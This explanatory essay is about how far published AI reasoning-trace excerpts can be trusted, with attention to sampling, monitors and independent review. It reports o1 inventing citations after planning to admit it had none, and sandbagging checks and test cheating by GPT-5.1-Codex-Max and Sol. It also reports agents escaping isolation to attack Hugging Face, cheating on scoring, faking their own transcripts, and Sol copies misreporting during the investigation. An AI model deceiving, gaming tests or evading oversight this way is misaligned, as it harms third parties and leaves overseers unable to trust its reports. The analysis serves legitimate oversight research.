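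The printed trace doesn't prove that the model usually succeeded, because OpenAI didn't say how many problems it tried or how often it ran each one. By the company's figures, o1-preview solved 44.6% of AIME problems on a single attempt. On a problem it solves at that rate, five attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.554⁵). Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked the best of five attempts, but the trace would look the same if it had.

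OpenAI (2024) printed a less flattering trace in its system card for o1. After a long conversation about detectors, a user asks the model to cite papers. The trace includes the line "references must not be invented" and a plan to say that the model can't find any. The model lists references anyway, starting with a 2018 article on X-ray optics. OpenAI couldn't find that article in a quick search.

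Someone who saw only the answer might have thought the false reference was an honest mistake. The trace makes that harder to believe, since the model had just written that such references would be imaginary. But like any trace, it doesn't show what caused the answer.

OpenAI replaced three parts of the exchange with short descriptions in brackets. One cut falls between the model's plan to admit there are no references and its statement that it will provide some. OpenAI describes the missing text only as the model explaining which topics it will cover, so a reader can't tell whether the trace included a reason for the change. The card also leaves out the earlier conversation, which could matter if, say, the user had already complained about missing citations.

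### From an excerpt to a rate

An excerpt like this proves that something happened at least once. To estimate how often it happens, a reader also needs to know how many traces the developer searched and how. If a fraction p of traces show a behavior and the developer searches n random traces with a perfect method, then:

chance of finding at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a developer searches 100,000 traces for a behavior. If the behavior occurs in one trace in 100,000, the developer has about a 63% chance of finding at least one case to publish. If it occurs in one trace in 100, the developer will find about 1,000 cases and can publish any of them. The public may see the same excerpt either way, even though the rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

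OpenAI did publish a count for o1. It had GPT-4o check 102,443 of o1-preview's responses to synthetic prompts, along with their traces, for deception. GPT-4o flagged 180, about 0.18%. In 91 of these, o1-preview had imagined a policy and withheld information because of it. In another 43, it had made something up and the trace suggested that it knew. OpenAI considered the remaining 46 relatively harmless.

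The 43 cases amount to about one response in 2,400. But OpenAI says they arose mainly when someone asked for references that the model couldn't look up, and it doesn't say how many prompts did that. Assuming all 43 cases came from such requests, the rate for them would be 4.3% if there were 1,000 requests and 43% if there were only 100. A student who wants citations needs this rate, which may be far higher than the overall one.

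The count also depends on the monitor's accuracy, which OpenAI reports was 92% on a small set of deceptive and honest examples. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses in the large search, it would have raised about 8,200 false alarms. It raised only 180 flags in all, so its false alarm rate there must have been much lower. But the accuracy figure combines false alarms and missed cases, so it can't be used to work out how many deceptive responses the monitor missed. If it missed half the invented facts, there were about 86 cases rather than 43.

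Finding nothing can be informative too, if the search was large enough. To get the highest rate that is compatible with finding no cases at 95% confidence, one solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 3,000 random traces, p is about 0.1%. That assumes the search catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit rises to 0.2%. The traces also have to come from the kind of use in question, because 3,000 clean traces about homework are weak evidence about an agent with access to a company's servers.

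### What METR could read

When Apollo Research tested o1 for deceptive behavior in 2024, it had no access to the raw traces and had to prompt the model for brief summaries of its reasoning. Those summaries were weak evidence, because when o1 was confronted about its misdeeds in those tests, it usually denied them or gave a false explanation. METR has since read raw traces from OpenAI models for its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its review of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), and the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

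| Subject | What the evaluators could read | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Traces from two versions of the model, through the API; METR analyzed 81 transcripts | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Raw traces, through the API | The same teams, on the same terms |
| Attack on Hugging Face (August 2026) | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, on OpenAI's premises | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work |

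METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had deliberately done badly on its tests. It ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over 51 of the transcripts and had people read the other 30. The monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

METR had earlier found that the same monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Even if the 51 transcripts were a random sample of such runs, a clean result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with sandbagging in up to about 7% of all such runs (solving (1 − 0.79p)⁵¹ = 0.05 for p). METR called its sample very limited and drew no confident conclusions. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it couldn't verify, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces.

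METR published an excerpt from a model's reasoning trace in an invented scenario. An executive named Kyle is about to delete the model but is trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model can cancel the call to emergency services. The trace includes the line "If Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", but the model then decides against the idea. METR also reports that the model didn't cancel the call in any of the ten runs, which the excerpt alone wouldn't show. But zero cancellations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and METR doesn't say how many of the ten traces considered the idea.

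Raw excerpts can also be evidence of things the publisher wasn't trying to illustrate. The o1 trace about references contains the phrase "no disclaim synergy with real references", and a coding trace METR printed from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mentions "code illusions". "Disclaim" and "illusions" are two of the words that OpenAI and Apollo Research found in strange places in o3's traces. The excerpts show that similar language existed before and after o3, but not how common it was.

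In its review of Sol, METR detected more cheating than it had from any public model on its usual test software. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that detects and reports such overt misbehavior would probably notice something worse. But it said it could become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. So a system card with fewer damaging excerpts than the last one isn't clearly good news. According to METR, telling whether a model is behaving better or just hiding its misbehavior better requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

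### The Hugging Face investigation

The largest outside reading of raw traces followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Most were copies of an unreleased internal model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, would assess the agents' behavior and publish the terms of their work.

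Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for learning how the attack worked, but would have led to an overestimate of the share of agents that took part. After the investigators reported that the data were incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for the address of the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

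The investigators then checked the coverage themselves. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. Readers of excerpts are usually in a much worse position, because they can't tell what else exists.

Even so, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. Roughly 700 of the 1,200 that used the board joined, or 58%. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, most of which never used the board. If it launched 20,000, about 3.5% joined the attack.

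The estimates also depended on the search criteria. Using a narrow definition, the investigators found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Some earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. The tampering partly succeeded, since at least 96 transcripts contain a faked record of a command or its output. The fakes the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but a skillful fake would have been harder to find.

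Nobody could read all of this in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used copies of Sol to search them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. When one copy described an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, it didn't say plainly that this was deceptive. Another copy reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors but expect they missed others, and they could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

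They could ask only the seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, which excluded how training had produced the behavior and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They could not run the internal model that made up most of the attackers, so they could not remove a sentence from a trace and rerun it. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw snippets of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property.

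The investigators paraphrased some excerpts, putting each paraphrase in curly brackets and adding marks where they weren't sure what the original meant. Readers can therefore see where the wording has changed and where the original was unclear, which the reasoning summaries in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products don't show. According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

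The snippets are not a random sample of the agents' reasoning. Someone asked in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum post about the report, whether the emotional language in the snippets was typical. A reply, apparently from one of the investigators, said that excitement seemed common but that they had been more likely to look at moments when agents made large advances. An agent that had just found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!", which is good evidence of how it reacted to the discovery but not of how agents usually write.

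OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI's account contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. Without the outside investigators, the public would probably have seen very little of what the agents wrote. The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its analysis. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each team had worked alone.

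### Damaging disclosures

Developers publish much that they could have withheld. OpenAI had no obvious need to print a trace in which o1 planned to admit it had no references but then supplied some. It also invited the investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete, and approved a review of Sol that reported record levels of cheating. Anthropic apparently admitted in its August 2026 risk report that it had exposed reasoning traces to grading pressure. thezvi's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that such pressure can remove the warning signs from a trace without removing the behavior.

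A damaging excerpt is more credible than a flattering one because a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. It is therefore strong evidence that the behavior occurred. But a developer might publish a mildly embarrassing trace and withhold a serious one, and readers could not tell from the excerpt whether anything worse existed.

Outside evaluation helps, but OpenAI kept a say in what these evaluators published. METR says it understood OpenAI's review of its two model reports to be a check for confidential material, and that it didn't change any conclusions or soften the tone as a result. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and tells the public not to treat the reviews as formal oversight. Readers can't know how many findings, if any, an evaluator was barred from publishing.

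One critic in the forum thread refuses to call the Hugging Face report independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The critic wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about incentives. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access and free use of the models. For this investigation, the free use was worth about $400,000.

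METR has criticized developers despite that dependence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The review concerned Anthropic's argument, not its models' traces, but it shows that an evaluator with privileged access can publicly disagree with a developer. It would be more reassuring if evaluators also said how often a developer had stopped them from doing so.

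### What would make an excerpt stronger

Most of the weaknesses in these excerpts come from missing information that the publisher already has. A developer could strengthen an excerpt considerably by publishing five things with it:

- **The denominator.** This means the number of traces searched and the number in which the behavior could have occurred, such as requests for references. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra comes close to this with the trace about a ceramic mug, since it also reports how often Astra followed instructions about what to write in its trace.
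- **The rule for choosing the example.** Picking a case at random from those found is best. Failing that, the publisher can describe the choice, as Greenblatt (2026) does in a short summary of the Hugging Face findings. He calls one example representative of the most severe attempts to deceive people that the investigators found, so readers know not to take it as typical.
- **The search method.** Readers need the prompt or keywords, the share of known cases that the search catches, and the share of innocent traces that it flags. The gap between 20% and 50% in the Hugging Face report shows how much the wording of a search can matter.
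- **The redactions.** The publisher can mark each cut, give its length and the reason for it, and avoid cutting the passage where the model changes its mind.
- **An outside reader.** The reader should draw the sample, not receive one that the developer has picked, and should be free to publish conclusions without the developer's approval.

METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With a log, outsiders could see how many incidents there were in total, not just the one a company chose to describe.

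These measures need not reveal much to competitors. For the invented references, OpenAI could have stated how many prompts asked for sources, attached the monitor's instructions, and printed all 43 traces in full. A competitor could do little with so few traces, but readers could have checked every reference, seen how often the model planned to refuse before inventing one, and looked for a reason at the point where it abandoned that plan.
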